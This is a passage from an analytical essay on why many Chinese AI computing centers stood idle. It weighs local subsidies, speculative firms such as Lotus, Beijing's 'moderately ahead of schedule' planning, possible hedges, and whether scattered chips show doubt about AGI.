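Hunan's grant may have done more harm through its design than through its size. It covers 10 percent of a builder's spending up to a limit of 20 million yuan, so a center that costs 200 million yuan gets the full 10 percent, while one that costs a billion gets only 2 percent. About 130 chips as fast as those in China Mobile's Harbin center would be enough to qualify. Even 200 million yuan would buy only about 2,000 A100s at their old price, far fewer than the 10,000 chips that CAICT considers necessary for pre-training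 a large model. The grant therefore covered the largest share of spending at centers of the size that later had trouble finding customers.

Vouchers may have worked against the remote hubs, because richer cities used them to keep computing work that a separate program was meant to draw west. The Strategist points out that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offered better terms than poorer western cities, and Wuhu's voucher budget is five times that of Guiyang and Gui'an.

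Builders could also profit from things other than computing. Fang Cunbao, a project manager in Beijing, told Chen that by the end of 2024 no sensible contractor or broker expected to make money directly from a data center, and that everyone he met wanted something else the government could offer. A data center project could qualify for cheap land, which a company could borrow against, and for green electricity, which it could sell back to the grid at a higher price. Chen also reports that middlemen exaggerated demand forecasts to collect subsidies.

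Land and power could be worth far more than Hunan's 20 million yuan, so this account would solve the puzzle of the small subsidies, but the evidence for it is thin. Fang is a named source with direct experience, but he spoke only about people he had met, and Chen names no project whose owner resold its power or borrowed against its land. No names or documents support the claim that middlemen inflated forecasts. Shan Zhiguang's warning about suppliers' sales plans makes that claim more believable, since a state researcher had no obvious reason to invent the problem.

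### Everyone sees the same opportunity

Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank, argues that overbuilding can happen without careless mayors or subsidies. Companies in a developing country can see from richer countries which industry is likely to grow next, so many invest in it at once. Lin calls this the wave phenomenon (潮涌现象). In a 2010 model he made with Wu Hemao and Xing Yiqing, each company is right about the industry's prospects but doesn't know how many others are building, so together they build too much capacity, like the three cities in the newsvendor example.

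Lin was thinking of industries that had already been proven in richer countries, such as steel and cars. In 2023 no country had proven how much AI computing would earn, so Chinese investors could misjudge demand as well as competition. Otherwise Lin's description fits, because investors all saw the same opportunity in the same month, when ChatGPT came out.

Lotus (莲花控股), an MSG maker in Henan, became the symbol of the rush. Chen cites it and a textile firm as examples of unlikely businesses that went into AI. Lotus bought its first servers in the autumn of 2023, and by late November the provincial securities regulator had sent it a warning letter and ordered it to explain itself publicly. It has published monthly progress reports since. According to the company's sales figures, computing brought in about 81 million yuan in 2024, or 3 percent of its revenue. Nearly all of the rest came from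 seasonings.

In December 2024 Lotus agreed to provide a Shanghai state-owned company with computing for five years for 555 million yuan. It planned to lease the 200 servers it needed for 497 million, so it would have been a middleman with a margin of about 10 percent before other costs. The servers never arrived, the two sides canceled the contract in April 2025, and Lotus paid 2 million yuan in compensation. In a filing printed in 中国证券报 (2026), Lotus listed 11 contracts that it had ended or reported as ended in 2025. Their total value was 1.23 billion yuan, ten times what its computing unit earned that year. Two of the customers, including a branch of China Mobile, had not paid on time.

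Customers were paying for nearly all of Lotus's servers, although Lotus otherwise looks like a clear case of speculation. Of its 540 servers, 88.5 percent were in use at the end of 2025 and 97.4 percent at the end of May 2026. Those percentages correspond exactly to 478 and 526 servers, so Lotus was evidently counting the servers that had a customer, not measuring how heavily they were used. At least two of its customers, Paratera and UCloud, rent computing to others, so some of the servers may have sat idle until those companies found customers of their own.

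The computing unit lost 29 million yuan in 2025, mainly because it wrote off 32 million yuan that it had paid in advance to a chip supplier and couldn't get back, and 12 million for the falling value of its equipment. Without those two items it would have made a profit. Then, with nearly all its servers rented, Lotus spent 200 million yuan on 4,000 more chips. They arrived in March 2026 but were still not in servers in July, because memory had become expensive and scarce, and Lotus had no customers for them.

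Other newcomers had mixed results. Hongjing (宏景科技) sold "smart city" technology when it listed in November 2022, and had no computing business. By the first half of 2025, computing made up 91 percent of its revenue, according to its auditors' reply to the Shenzhen exchange. The company was profitable again after a loss in 2024, although its margin on computing had fallen from 20 to 12 percent in two years. Litong (利通电子), which stamps metal parts, also reported much higher revenue from computing in 2024, but its overall profit before one-off items fell by 71 percent as its old business declined. Pingzhi (平治信息), a digital reading company, announced nine winning bids for computing work, but Huxiu found that only three had led to signed contracts.

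Companies like these went into computing because their old business was declining or they wanted a new one. They were speculating, and some lost money, but a listed company has to sell what it builds or explain the loss to its shareholders and stock exchange. Most of the centers that CAICT criticized belonged to others. Lotus, an MSG maker, found customers for its servers, while a half-empty park in western China did not. This suggests that the soft budget explains more of the idleness than inexperience does.

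### Solar panels, cars and chips

If Chinese governments and companies overbuild in every industry that Beijing favors, idle data centers are weak evidence of what anyone expects from AGI. Solar power is the usual comparison. The International Energy Agency expected the world's factories to be able to make more than 1,100 gigawatts of solar panels a year by the end of 2024, more than twice what customers would install. Most of those factories are in China. China's statistics bureau reported that factories making cars of all kinds ran at about 72 percent of capacity in 2024, while the consultancy Gasgoo estimated about half. Estimates of data center utilization also disagree.

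Local governments and companies also overbuilt solar factories, which had nothing to do with preparing for AGI. The idle data centers are therefore evidence about the state's expectations of AGI only if the surplus was larger than, or different in kind from, the surpluses that speculative overbuilding produced in other industries.

Many city governments chose the same industries. The research institute of the business news outlet Yicai counted the industries that cities named in their new five-year plans, and 赛格大道 reproduces the results. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 257 named the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft, 212 named new materials, 119 named AI, which ranked 14th, and 113 named semiconductors. The plans date from around 2026, when empty computing centers were already notorious, so AI might have ranked higher in 2023. Xi Jinping criticized this habit of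 choosing the same industries when he asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles.

The comparison with factories is imperfect because a factory with too much capacity can cut its prices and export the surplus, as Chinese makers of solar panels and cars did. A county can't do this with a computing center that has no engineers and the wrong chips. The same degree of overbuilding could therefore leave data centers emptier than factories, so the 30 percent estimates don't prove that cities were more reckless about computing than about cars.

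Beijing also made a strong and lasting commitment to solar panels and electric cars, and China came to lead the world in both, with waste along the way. Semiconductors are an even closer parallel because foreign controls made them a national priority too. In Wuhan, the chip company HSMC planned to invest 128 billion yuan but collapsed around 2020 before it had a working production line. Its failure was poor evidence that Chinese leaders didn't care about making advanced chips, and an empty computing hall in Gansu is equally poor evidence that they don't care about AI.

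### What local speculation leaves out

The telecom companies, which belong to the central government, were among the biggest builders, so cities and small companies can't account for all of this capacity. 缪 counted 791 tender announcements for AI centers in the first half of 2024, five times as many as a year earlier. (The count is higher than 赛格大道's 458 for the whole year, probably because one project can lead to several announcements.) Governments issued 34 percent of the announcements. The telecom companies issued 56 percent, and their managers don't compete with mayors for promotion. Private companies rarely have to publish tenders, so these shares understate their part in the boom.

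Beijing also helped start the race to build. MIIT's 2023 action plan set numerical goals for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which gave every province a reason to report progress each year. The goals were modest compared with what followed. 刘 (2024) reported in *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速* that China had 76 EFLOPS of AI computing in June 2024, against a target of about 105 by the end of 2025. According to 缪, the three telecom companies planned to add about another 19 EFLOPS in the second half of 2024. If they did, everyone else together needed to add only about 10 EFLOPS in the following year to meet the target.

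Based on local governments' published plans, 缪 expected them to build 107 EFLOPS in 2025, ten times what was still needed to meet the target. Some cities probably counted their capacity at a lower numerical precision, as Ningxia did, but even a fifth of that amount would have been twice what was needed. CAICT's figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 is also at a lower precision, so it isn't a measure of how far China exceeded the target. Data Center Knowledge reported in September 2024 that China planned 50 AI centers by 2025 and that an estimated 70 were already under construction. Local officials could tell from the targets what Beijing wanted to hear about, but the targets can't explain why cities planned so much.

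The ministries' plans also set limits. The July 2024 action plan ruled out, in principle, new large data centers in cities where existing ones were less than half full. Local governments followed the instructions to expand more eagerly than they followed these limits, as one would expect when officials compete for promotion by delivering economic growth.

### Would AI pay, or would the state?

A speculative builder in 2023 could have expected AI companies to soon rent a great deal of computing. The builder could instead have expected a reward from the state whether or not those companies did, which is not a belief about AI.

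A builder's purchases suggest whether it expected customers. A company that only wants land, a power permit or coverage in the provincial news can stop at the building, but serving customers also takes chips and engineers to keep them running. The half-empty center in a western city looks more like the work of a company that didn't expect customers, although a builder that couldn't get good chips would also have left racks empty. Lotus seems to have expected them, since a small subsidy would hardly justify the terms on which it borrowed. It paid 7.5 percent interest on its first loan for servers, and its better machines cost about 2.4 million yuan each and earned about 55,000 yuan a month in the spring of 2026. At that rate, a server takes 44 months to pay for itself, before interest and electricity.

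Even Lotus, however, depended on the state as a customer. In early 2026, more than 80 percent of the value of its ten largest current contracts came from the company that runs China's education and research network and an infrastructure company owned by the city of Shenzhen. Both presumably had a use for the computing. But a server that a public body rents is weaker evidence of commercial demand for AI than one that ByteDance rents, and an investor who counted on public customers was betting partly on public budgets.

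The two beliefs also changed at different times. In 2023 many investors thought hundreds of Chinese companies would train their own models. By late 2024, if Fang is right, the remaining newcomers cared mostly about what they could get from the government. Construction continued after the first belief had faded. In July 2026 builders in Qingyang started work on a 5.1-billion-yuan center with 8,860 racks in its first phase, and Jinan began a similar project. 赛格大道 reports that both are designed for clusters of 100,000 chips. By then customers like ByteDance wanted large halls, so these cities may have learned from the failure of small centers. They may equally have copied the latest fashion, since in 赛格大道's account neither had announced a tenant of that size.

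Early builders who equipped small centers for pre-training, as Hong Rui described to Wallstreetcn, overestimated how profitable training would be, and their idle servers are evidence of that misplaced confidence. Builders who came later for land and permits may have had no opinion about frontier training. Their confidence was in Beijing's enthusiasm for AI, because they expected officials to keep rewarding anything to do with it.

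## Was the spare capacity a deliberate hedge?

Since before ChatGPT, Chinese leaders had been telling officials to build digital infrastructure ahead of demand, so builders had some reason to count on Beijing's enthusiasm. If central planners wanted spare computing capacity, some of the idle data centers may have suited them, even if the mayors who opened them had other aims.

A hedge here is capacity that someone knowingly builds ahead of demand because running short would be worse than having too much. A company that hedges expects part of a hall to stay empty and accepts the cost, whereas a company that expects to fill the hall next year and fails has made a mistake.

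### "Moderately ahead of schedule"

Chinese planners call early building "moderately ahead of schedule" (适度超前), a phrase they applied to transport in the 2011 five-year plan. Railways take years to build, and in a fast-growing economy the passengers usually came.

The phrase does not appear in the NDRC's May 2021 plan for the East Data West Computing hubs. There, the NDRC told regions not to rush in together and leave supply and demand out of balance. But by the end of that year, the NDRC and three other central bodies were using the phrase for data centers in their plan for greener data centers and 5G mobile networks, *贯彻落实碳达峰碳中和目标要求推动数据中心和5G等新型基础设施绿色高质量发展实施方案*.

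The Communist Party's top economic commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, gave the phrase more weight on April 26, 2022. According to Xinhua's report of the meeting, the commission wanted infrastructure built moderately ahead of schedule where it would lead industry or protect national security, but told officials to limit how far ahead they built. Its long list of projects included cloud computing and AI platforms, along with airports and rural roads. Officials were to consider a project's wider benefits as well as its finances, which gave them grounds for accepting some losses.

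The commission also hoped to raise domestic demand, at a time when Shanghai was in lockdown. A government that builds early to create work in a slump gets much of what it wants as soon as construction starts, even if no one uses the building later. This reason for building ahead is different from hedging against a shortage.

In its action plan of October 2023, which set the targets for AI computing, MIIT told builders to follow market demand. Five months later, in the State Council's 2024 work report, Premier Li Qiang returned to the older phrase and asked for digital infrastructure moderately ahead of schedule and a national computing system. English readers could easily miss the phrase, because an official translation, *New Initiatives*, has "appropriately future-oriented digital infrastructure." In the same report, Li warned against overcapacity and redundant projects. He also told officials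 to prepare economic policies in advance, with room to spare, for quick use when needed, but he made no such request about computing.

By March 2026 the slogan included the warning. The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) calls for infrastructure that is moderately but "not excessively" ahead of demand, and lists East Data West Computing among the projects to build this way. Central officials had thus accepted since 2021 that some capacity would come before its customers, but this does not show how much they accepted.

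### How far ahead was "moderately"?

Officials never put a number on the word, but their targets limit what they could have meant by it. In July 2021, as Yang Jie reported, MIIT wanted average utilization to reach 55 percent by the end of the year and 60 percent by the end of 2023, while the number of racks grew by about 20 percent a year. Two years of that growth would give China 44 percent more racks, so the capacity in use would have to grow by 57 percent to meet the utilization target. MIIT was counting on demand to grow faster than capacity, which is inconsistent with trying to build up a reserve.

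The late-2021 plan for data centers and 5G put utilization in the west at 30 percent and aimed for more than 50 percent by 2025. At 30 percent, 70 of every 100 units are idle. Serving the same customers at 50 percent would take only 60 units, 30 of them idle, so the planners considered at least 40 of the 70 idle units too many.

The plan did allow for a slow start. It ruled out new clusters and large data centers in areas where less than half of the rack space had equipment, but it counted only centers that had been open for more than a year in calculating that share.

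The same plan barred local governments, in principle, from giving land or tax breaks to new data centers outside the hubs. Shaanxi and Hunan, which have no hub, subsidized theirs anyway. They could cite another central plan, issued by MIIT in 2023, which encouraged local governments to try combining subsidies, loans and guarantees for important computing projects. It is hard to see these data centers as a deliberate central reserve when one set of central rules discouraged them and another supported them.

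### A surge in demand for AI

Planners in Beijing could have been hedging against a sudden rise in demand for AI, a loss of access to foreign chips, or wind and solar farms producing more electricity than anyone could use. Only the first is directly about whether AI would pay off.

There is little evidence that the spare capacity was meant to prepare for a surge in AI. Che reported that Shan Zhiguang warned of a glut, partly because of centers "built too early." Shan's institute belongs to the NDRC, and he would hardly have complained that the centers were early if he had thought of them as a reserve. When demand did surge in 2026, many of the idle centers were too small or had the wrong chips to help.

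A reserve for frontier training would need large clusters of good chips. In the 2026 five-year plan, the government promises only to assess the case for building very large AI clusters. The plan uses the same wording for an international research station on the moon, which suggests an early stage of planning rather than doubt. Still, three years after the rush began, the plan did not commit the central government to the kind of capacity this hedge would have needed first.

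Damien Ma, who directs the research center Carnegie China, suggests that the state might also be holding capacity for AI companies through the data centers it backs. In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026), he cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American cloud companies outspent the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by roughly eight to one. One reason may be that Chinese technology companies rely on state-backed data centers as much as on their own.

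ByteDance and Alibaba may rely on the state telecom operators for some of their computing, but they can't have been relying much on the unused centers. ByteDance rents from commercial landlords, and Alibaba's cloud had almost no idle chips while many state-backed centers stood half empty. This makes it less likely that the state was using the spare capacity to carry part of the companies' risk.

### A guaranteed buyer for Chinese chips

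The case for a hedge against losing foreign chips is much stronger. A Chinese chip company needs large orders to pay for its next design, and private customers are slow to place them while Nvidia's chips are better. A state-funded data center can place those orders. The chip company gets paid whether or not anyone uses the chips, so the hedge can work even if many of them sit idle.

It also predates the American controls on advanced AI chips, which began in October 2022. In the 2021 hub plan, the NDRC wanted large-scale use of server chips, operating systems and databases as part of a push for independent innovation, but it did not list AI chips. MIIT's 2023 plan encouraged data centers to use "secure and trustworthy" hardware, an official term that in practice favors Chinese products, and proposed trials of key components, including GPUs.

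Che described tacit orders to put Chinese processors and memory first, and by 2024 many government-backed projects were under them. The agreement for the 14-billion-yuan center in Jixi named only Chinese suppliers, including the chip start-up EnFlame and the server maker Sugon. Che does not identify who gave the orders, and because they were tacit, there is no document to check. But a former SenseTime manager gave a similar account, and later policy makes both accounts easier to believe.

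In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's leadership body, held a study session on AI. It was the first since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi called for AI hardware and software under China's own control, and the official account lists government procurement as one means of support. That November, Reuters reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new data centers with state funding. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove such chips or cancel plans to buy them.

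The Strategist reports that in the same month China introduced electricity subsidies of up to 50 percent for data centers with Chinese chips. These followed restrictions that kept the country's technology giants from buying Nvidia's most advanced products. Halving the price of electricity offsets the extra power bill of a chip that uses twice as much electricity for the same work. But electricity makes up only about 5 percent of the cost of a large AI data center by Aqib Zakaria's estimate, so the discount would seldom decide which chips a company bought, and the restrictions probably mattered more.

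Beijing's subsidies paid data centers to run Chinese chips. A half-empty center with Nvidia chips would get nothing, and one that kept Chinese chips in reserve would get little, because idle chips use little electricity. The Strategist also interprets the subsidies as a sign of weak demand. Given these terms, that seems wrong, or at least incomplete.

The November 2025 measures came too late to explain why centers ordered in 2023 and 2024 sat idle. The tacit orders could explain part of it, since incompatible chips kept some customers away. Nobody has estimated how many of the idle centers would have found customers if they had been free to choose their chips.

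Even officials who bought Chinese chips as insurance, to protect the domestic industry, had good reason to want them used. Huawei earns revenue from a server that nobody switches on, but its engineers learn almost nothing from it. The company also needs programmers to find faults in its chips and adapt software to them. In its passage on key technologies such as chips, the 2026 five-year plan has a slogan for this, 以用促攻, which means roughly that use should drive breakthroughs.

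The purchase is also weak evidence of what those officials expected from AGI. A government can want its own processors for banks, telephone networks and the armed forces without expecting frontier training to bring returns soon.

### Surplus wind and solar power

Wind and solar farms in western China sometimes have to cut their output because the grid can't carry the electricity or nobody nearby needs it. Engineers call this curtailment, and The Strategist reports rates of more than 30 percent in the region.

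Ma thinks Beijing wants data centers to absorb the surplus. In the 2026 to 2030 energy plan, released in late June 2026, officials treat computing as a source of electricity demand and want to connect it directly to clean power. In the previous plan, they classed data centers as new infrastructure and didn't mention direct connections. Ma's map shows the largest clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions with the most curtailment. Beijing may also have a trade motive. China exported a record 68 gigawatts of solar panels in March 2026, and rich countries were objecting to the growth of its clean energy exports, so using more at home would help.

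The basic idea predates the energy plan. The NDRC was already encouraging the hubs to run on wind and solar power in 2021, and MIIT's 2023 plan supported using that power close to its source. The data centers' locations are weaker evidence of a deliberate hedge than they appear, because regions with surplus electricity also tend to have low power prices and plenty of land, and builders might have chosen them for those reasons alone.

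The wish to use surplus power can explain why a data center is in Ningxia, but it makes the idleness more puzzling. An idle server uses much less electricity than a busy one, and an empty rack uses none, so planners with this motive would need the chips to run.

The owners could do without constant use only if they ran the chips when surplus power was available and stopped them at other times. There is no sign that anyone did this, although running the chips for only the eight sunniest hours of the day would leave them idle two-thirds of the time, which is close to the usual estimates. It would also be foolish, because the chips cost far more than their electricity.

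### How Beijing pays for a reserve

The Chinese government has ways to pay for idle capacity when it wants it. Since January 2024, coal power plants have received a yearly payment for being available, under a scheme that the NDRC helped design. In most provinces the payment started at about 100 yuan per kilowatt, so a one-gigawatt plant would get around 100 million yuan a year even if it seldom ran. The plant loses some of the money if it can't deliver power when the grid operator calls on it. The NDRC also oversees the agency that manages the state's reserves of grain, oil and metals, and that agency has to replace old grain before it spoils.

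No similar payment for idle computing is known. In its 2023 plan, MIIT asked for regular inspections, emergency plans and backup systems, but these were meant to prevent failures at data centers already in use and would not keep an unused cluster ready for a customer. In November 2025, CAICT was still urging centers to improve their operating skills.

Empty halls, like the one for 100,000 chips in the western park, come closer to a sensible reserve and are the cheapest kind. But central rules discouraged them by judging regions on their rack-up rate, the share of racks filled with equipment. A city that kept halls half-empty for future use risked losing permission to build new ones. It could protect itself by buying chips before it had any use for them, which is the most expensive kind of reserve.

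Spare capacity in Gansu also helps little in a shortage unless users in Shanghai can send work there. In 2021 the NDRC wanted the hubs to share computing, but in October 2023 MIIT was still proposing to "explore" standards and platforms for doing so. By then local builders had created many "computing islands" with different standards, according to *织就算力一张网* (2026), an article on the national computing network.

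Officials seem to have discovered that they had spare capacity and then looked for a way to use it. A later action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, sets deadlines of 2026 for common standards and 2028 for basic nationwide connection of public computing. China Daily's Ma Si reported in *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (2025) that the national platform was under construction that August, and in March 2026 the five-year plan still listed a platform for monitoring and dispatching computing as work to be done. By July a center in Zhengzhou was sending work to different kinds of chips in different regions. Most of the idle centers were years old before they could be used this way.

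### Dark fiber

Idle capacity can turn out to be valuable even if nobody planned it, as America's dark fiber did. Sixth Tone mentions Britain's railway bubble of the 1840s as another example. These examples support keeping the Chinese centers open, but they have little to do with why anyone built them.

The companies that laid the American cables were not hedging. Many of them believed a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed that it was doubling only about once a year. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest owners of such cables, went bankrupt in 2002, and others benefited from the cables. WorldCom did not foresee the streaming video that later used such cables, so the high rents for H100 chips in 2026 don't prove that Chinese investors foresaw AI agents.

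Spare fiber was also much cheaper to own. Most of the cost of a new route is digging the trench, so a company that is digging anyway can add cables for little more. Suppose a trench costs 90 million yuan and each of ten cables costs 1 million. Leaving nine cables dark idles 90 percent of the cables but ties up only 9 percent of the money. In a data center where chips make up 70 percent of the cost, leaving 70 percent of the chips idle ties up 49 percent of the money.

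The difference grows with time because cables last for decades and chips for only a few years. Sixth Tone hopes that local governments and investors will let the centers stay idle for a little while. That is reasonable for the halls and power lines, but not for the chips.

### A "necessary evil"

Jimmy Goodrich, a technology adviser to the American research organization RAND, gave Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review a milder version of the hedge argument in 2025. He said the central government would probably see underused data centers as a "necessary evil" in developing an important capability, and would clean up the failed projects later. The prediction was plausible because Beijing had tolerated waste in solar panels and electric cars on the way to leading both industries.

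But Goodrich was an outsider predicting how officials would react to waste that already existed. Tolerating empty data centers takes much less foresight than ordering them as a reserve. He did not claim that Beijing had ordered them for that purpose, and he blamed the problem largely on inexperienced companies and local governments that had followed the hype.

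## Does the waste show weak belief that frontier training would soon pay off?

A government may also tolerate empty data centers because it is in no hurry. If Chinese leaders had expected frontier training to bring large returns within a few years, they would have had good reason to gather the country's best chips in one place. They left many of those chips scattered, which suggests they expected less.

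The best-known version of this argument comes from a debate between two invented characters that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in early 2025. The Believer thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and the Skeptic doubts it. ChinaTalk counts someone as a believer only if they expect AI to surpass people at essentially all cognitive work within years rather than decades, and soon enough to justify enormous investments. An official who expects AGI in 2050 would therefore count as a doubter.

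### The argument from scattered chips

The Believer says that China has no clusters of 100,000 chips because American export controls keep the chips out. The Skeptic answers that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several such clusters, but that their owners spread them over many small clusters, many of which were underused. The Skeptic argues that someone convinced that AGI was near would have brought the chips together, and concludes that China had enough chips but too little belief in AGI.

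This argument depends much more on the chips being scattered than on their being idle. If the same chips had run day and night in a thousand small centers, they still would not have been training a frontier model, and the Skeptic could have drawn the same conclusion. A single cluster of 100,000 chips would have been evidence against the Skeptic even if it stood idle half the time. Idleness matters mainly because it makes the scattering harder to excuse, since owners lose almost no income by lending idle chips to a national project.

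The Skeptic also cites a call for research proposals from MIIT, which listed AGI as a focus area alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The AGI projects were to set up data centers with just 1,024 GPUs by 2025, or 128 ordinary eight-chip servers. Because a ministry in Beijing wrote the call, it is better evidence of what the central government thinks than an empty data center in Gansu. But the ministry probably wouldn't have used a research call to order a national training cluster, so the small number shows only that this program was modest.

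### What a thousand chips can train

Developers measure a training run by the total number of calculations it takes:

operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × efficiency × time

An Nvidia H100 can do 989 trillion calculations per second, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A center running 1,000 of them at 40 percent efficiency would do about 3 × 10^24 calculations in 90 days.

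Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's AI company released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, the most of any training run with a public estimate. Matching that in 90 days would take about 160 of these centers. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a leading run in mid-2026 would have needed about 800 centers.

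The table shows how long several sites would need for a training run the size of Grok 4's. The times are based on 40 percent efficiency at every site, which favors the Chinese sites because Blablová and Rahman report that large clusters of Huawei chips have usually been inefficient. The figures for Horinger and the two American sites come from Epoch AI.

| Site | Capacity in H100s | Time needed |
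|---|---|---|
| A center with 1,024 H100s | 1,024 | 39 years |
| China Mobile, Harbin | About 7,000 | Almost 6 years |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee, September 2024 | 100,000 | 5 months |
| Huawei, Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 6 months |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | Under 2 weeks |

The Harbin center shows that the Skeptic exaggerates a little. State-owned China Mobile put 18,000 Chinese chips in one place there. On paper, those chips could repeat Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model in a little over five months. That was a respectable capacity for 2024, but Colossus 1 had 14 times as much.

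### Why 160 small centers are not one large one

Small centers can't simply pool their capacity, because chips that train the same model have to keep exchanging results. Suppose each center has a copy of a model with a trillion parameters and works on its own share of the data. After each step, it has to send its corrections to the others. At two bytes per parameter, that is 2,000 gigabytes, which would take 160 seconds to send over a line that carries 100 gigabits per second. If the calculations for each step took 20 seconds, the chips would sit idle almost 90 percent of the time. Inside a server, Nvidia's links move up to 900 gigabytes per second for each chip, about 70 times as much as that line carries for a whole center.

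Breakdowns add to the problem. If each of 160 centers were available 99 percent of the time, all of them would be available at once only about 20 percent of the time.

Engineers can reduce the waiting by exchanging results less often or compressing them, and Epoch AI thinks developers may spread training over more clusters as runs grow. China has tested the idea too. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post by the data center services company Introl, describes a test network that opened in December 2025, links 40 cities and is said to reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. Even if that figure is right, the centers would still need matching chips, and 160 owners would still need a reason to lend them to the same developer for three months. Collecting the chips in a few large halls would have been easier than connecting the small centers.

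### How many good chips did China have?

The Skeptic counts chips without accounting for their speed. According to Blablová and Rahman, about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. The United States banned H800 sales in late 2023, so most of the 2024 deliveries were probably H20s. An H20 does about 148 trillion calculations per second, 15 percent of an H100's speed, although its fast memory makes it good at inference.

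If all one million chips had been H20s, they would have equaled about 150,000 H100s in computing power. Huawei reportedly made another 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that year, equal to about 76,000 H100s. The combined 226,000 H100 equivalents would fill only about two clusters the size of Colossus 1, compared with twelve if the chips were counted ignoring differences in performance.

Two such clusters would still have been a serious frontier effort in 2024. A 90-day training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 160,000 H100s, so China's entire supply for the year could have supported one, but only by displacing most other uses. Export controls therefore made frontier training much harder for China without ruling it out. The Skeptic's conclusion still holds after this correction, but it is weaker, because bringing the chips together would have meant giving up far more of their other uses than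 the Skeptic suggests.

The argument also combines two groups of chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered large numbers of H20s, and there is no sign that these were in half-empty local centers. Many of those centers had Chinese chips instead. If every Huawei chip made in 2024 had gone to a local center and 70 percent had stood idle, the idle chips would have equaled about 53,000 H100s, roughly half of Colossus 1. Some centers also had idle Nvidia chips, but Beijing could have collected far fewer than a million chips at little cost.

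Those chips were also hard to train on, partly because of the software and hardware faults that kept other customers away. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of them on Western chips. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware came out in January 2024. Huawei's publicly known training runs used only several thousand chips. Building a training cluster of 100,000 Huawei chips in 2024 would have required engineers to do something nobody had done, so an official could have rejected the idea without having any doubts about AGI.

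China's shortage of AI chips has lasted. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia had access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, as Huawei did. CFR, the American think tank, expects the shortage to worsen. It calculates that three million imported Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029, and let it build some of the largest AI data centers in the world.

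Beijing's reaction to the H200 is more revealing than the idle centers because central officials chose it themselves. When the United States relaxed its controls on the chip, Beijing limited imports to help Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government that expected frontier training to pay off within two years would probably have taken the chips and worried about its own industry later, though it might have refused them for fear that Washington would cut off the supply again. The decision still suggests that Beijing was planning for a long contest. But it is evidence of what officials believed in 2026, and weaker evidence of what they believed when the centers were built.

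### The companies that wanted AGI

In the United States, companies rather than the federal government assembled the largest training clusters. The Skeptic's test of whether the state gathered the chips would therefore also have suggested, in 2024, that the American government doubted frontier training would soon pay off. Chinese leaders have more control over companies than American leaders do, so their failure to act is stronger evidence of doubt. Even so, companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do most of the frontier training in China, and they don't own the local centers.

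Some leaders of these companies expect AGI. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek: "Our destination is AGI." Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI his company's ultimate goal, and Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan (about 52 billion dollars) to cloud and AI equipment over three years. This is evidence against the Skeptic's claim that no investor in China would make a large bet on AGI, although the money also pays for ordinary cloud services. The Skeptic replies that Alibaba's plan comes to about 17.5 billion dollars a year, while Amazon alone spent 77.8 billion in 2024.

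These companies had little use for the idle centers either. Even Alibaba, whose own cloud was almost full, treated them much as an official with no interest in AGI would have. The fact that the centers sat empty is therefore poor evidence that officials doubted frontier training would soon pay off.

A cluster's purpose doesn't reveal its owner's beliefs either. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia for inference, and has no current plans to train on them. The site is in Ulanqab and could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Yet DeepSeek's founder has said openly that he wants AGI. If a state-owned company had announced the same plan, outsiders might have taken it as proof that China cared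 only about applications.

Companies have also begun doing what the Skeptic said nobody in China was doing. Epoch AI's satellite images show that builders began clearing land for Huawei's Horinger site in October 2023, more than a year before the ChinaTalk debate. The first building opened in June 2025 with chips equivalent to about 19,000 H100s, and by August 2026 the site had more than four times that capacity. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a report by the food delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

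But China is gathering chips later and on a smaller scale than the United States. Google had a site equal to 80,000 H100s in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, two years before Horinger reached that size. By then the largest American sites had grown much larger, and Horinger has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Weaker belief in an early payoff, scarcer chips or less money could each explain the delay, and the dates alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

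Chinese AI start-ups had less money than American ones. Microsoft put $14 billion into OpenAI, while Alibaba put about $1 billion into Moonshot, one of China's best-funded AI start-ups. The Skeptic treats such gaps as a sign of doubt, but Chinese venture capital was also in a slump. Two Chinese AI start-ups, Zhipu and MiniMax, have since gone public.

Many of the data centers in western China are irrelevant to this question. In 2023 China had 633 large and very large data centers but only 60 AI centers, according to Hanso. *China's AI compute centers*, a report by the consultancy Sinolytics, points out that many sites in the west still concentrate on general-purpose computing and storage. An empty storage hall in Guizhou that was planned in 2021, for example, isn't evidence of what anyone thought of frontier training.

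### One term with two meanings

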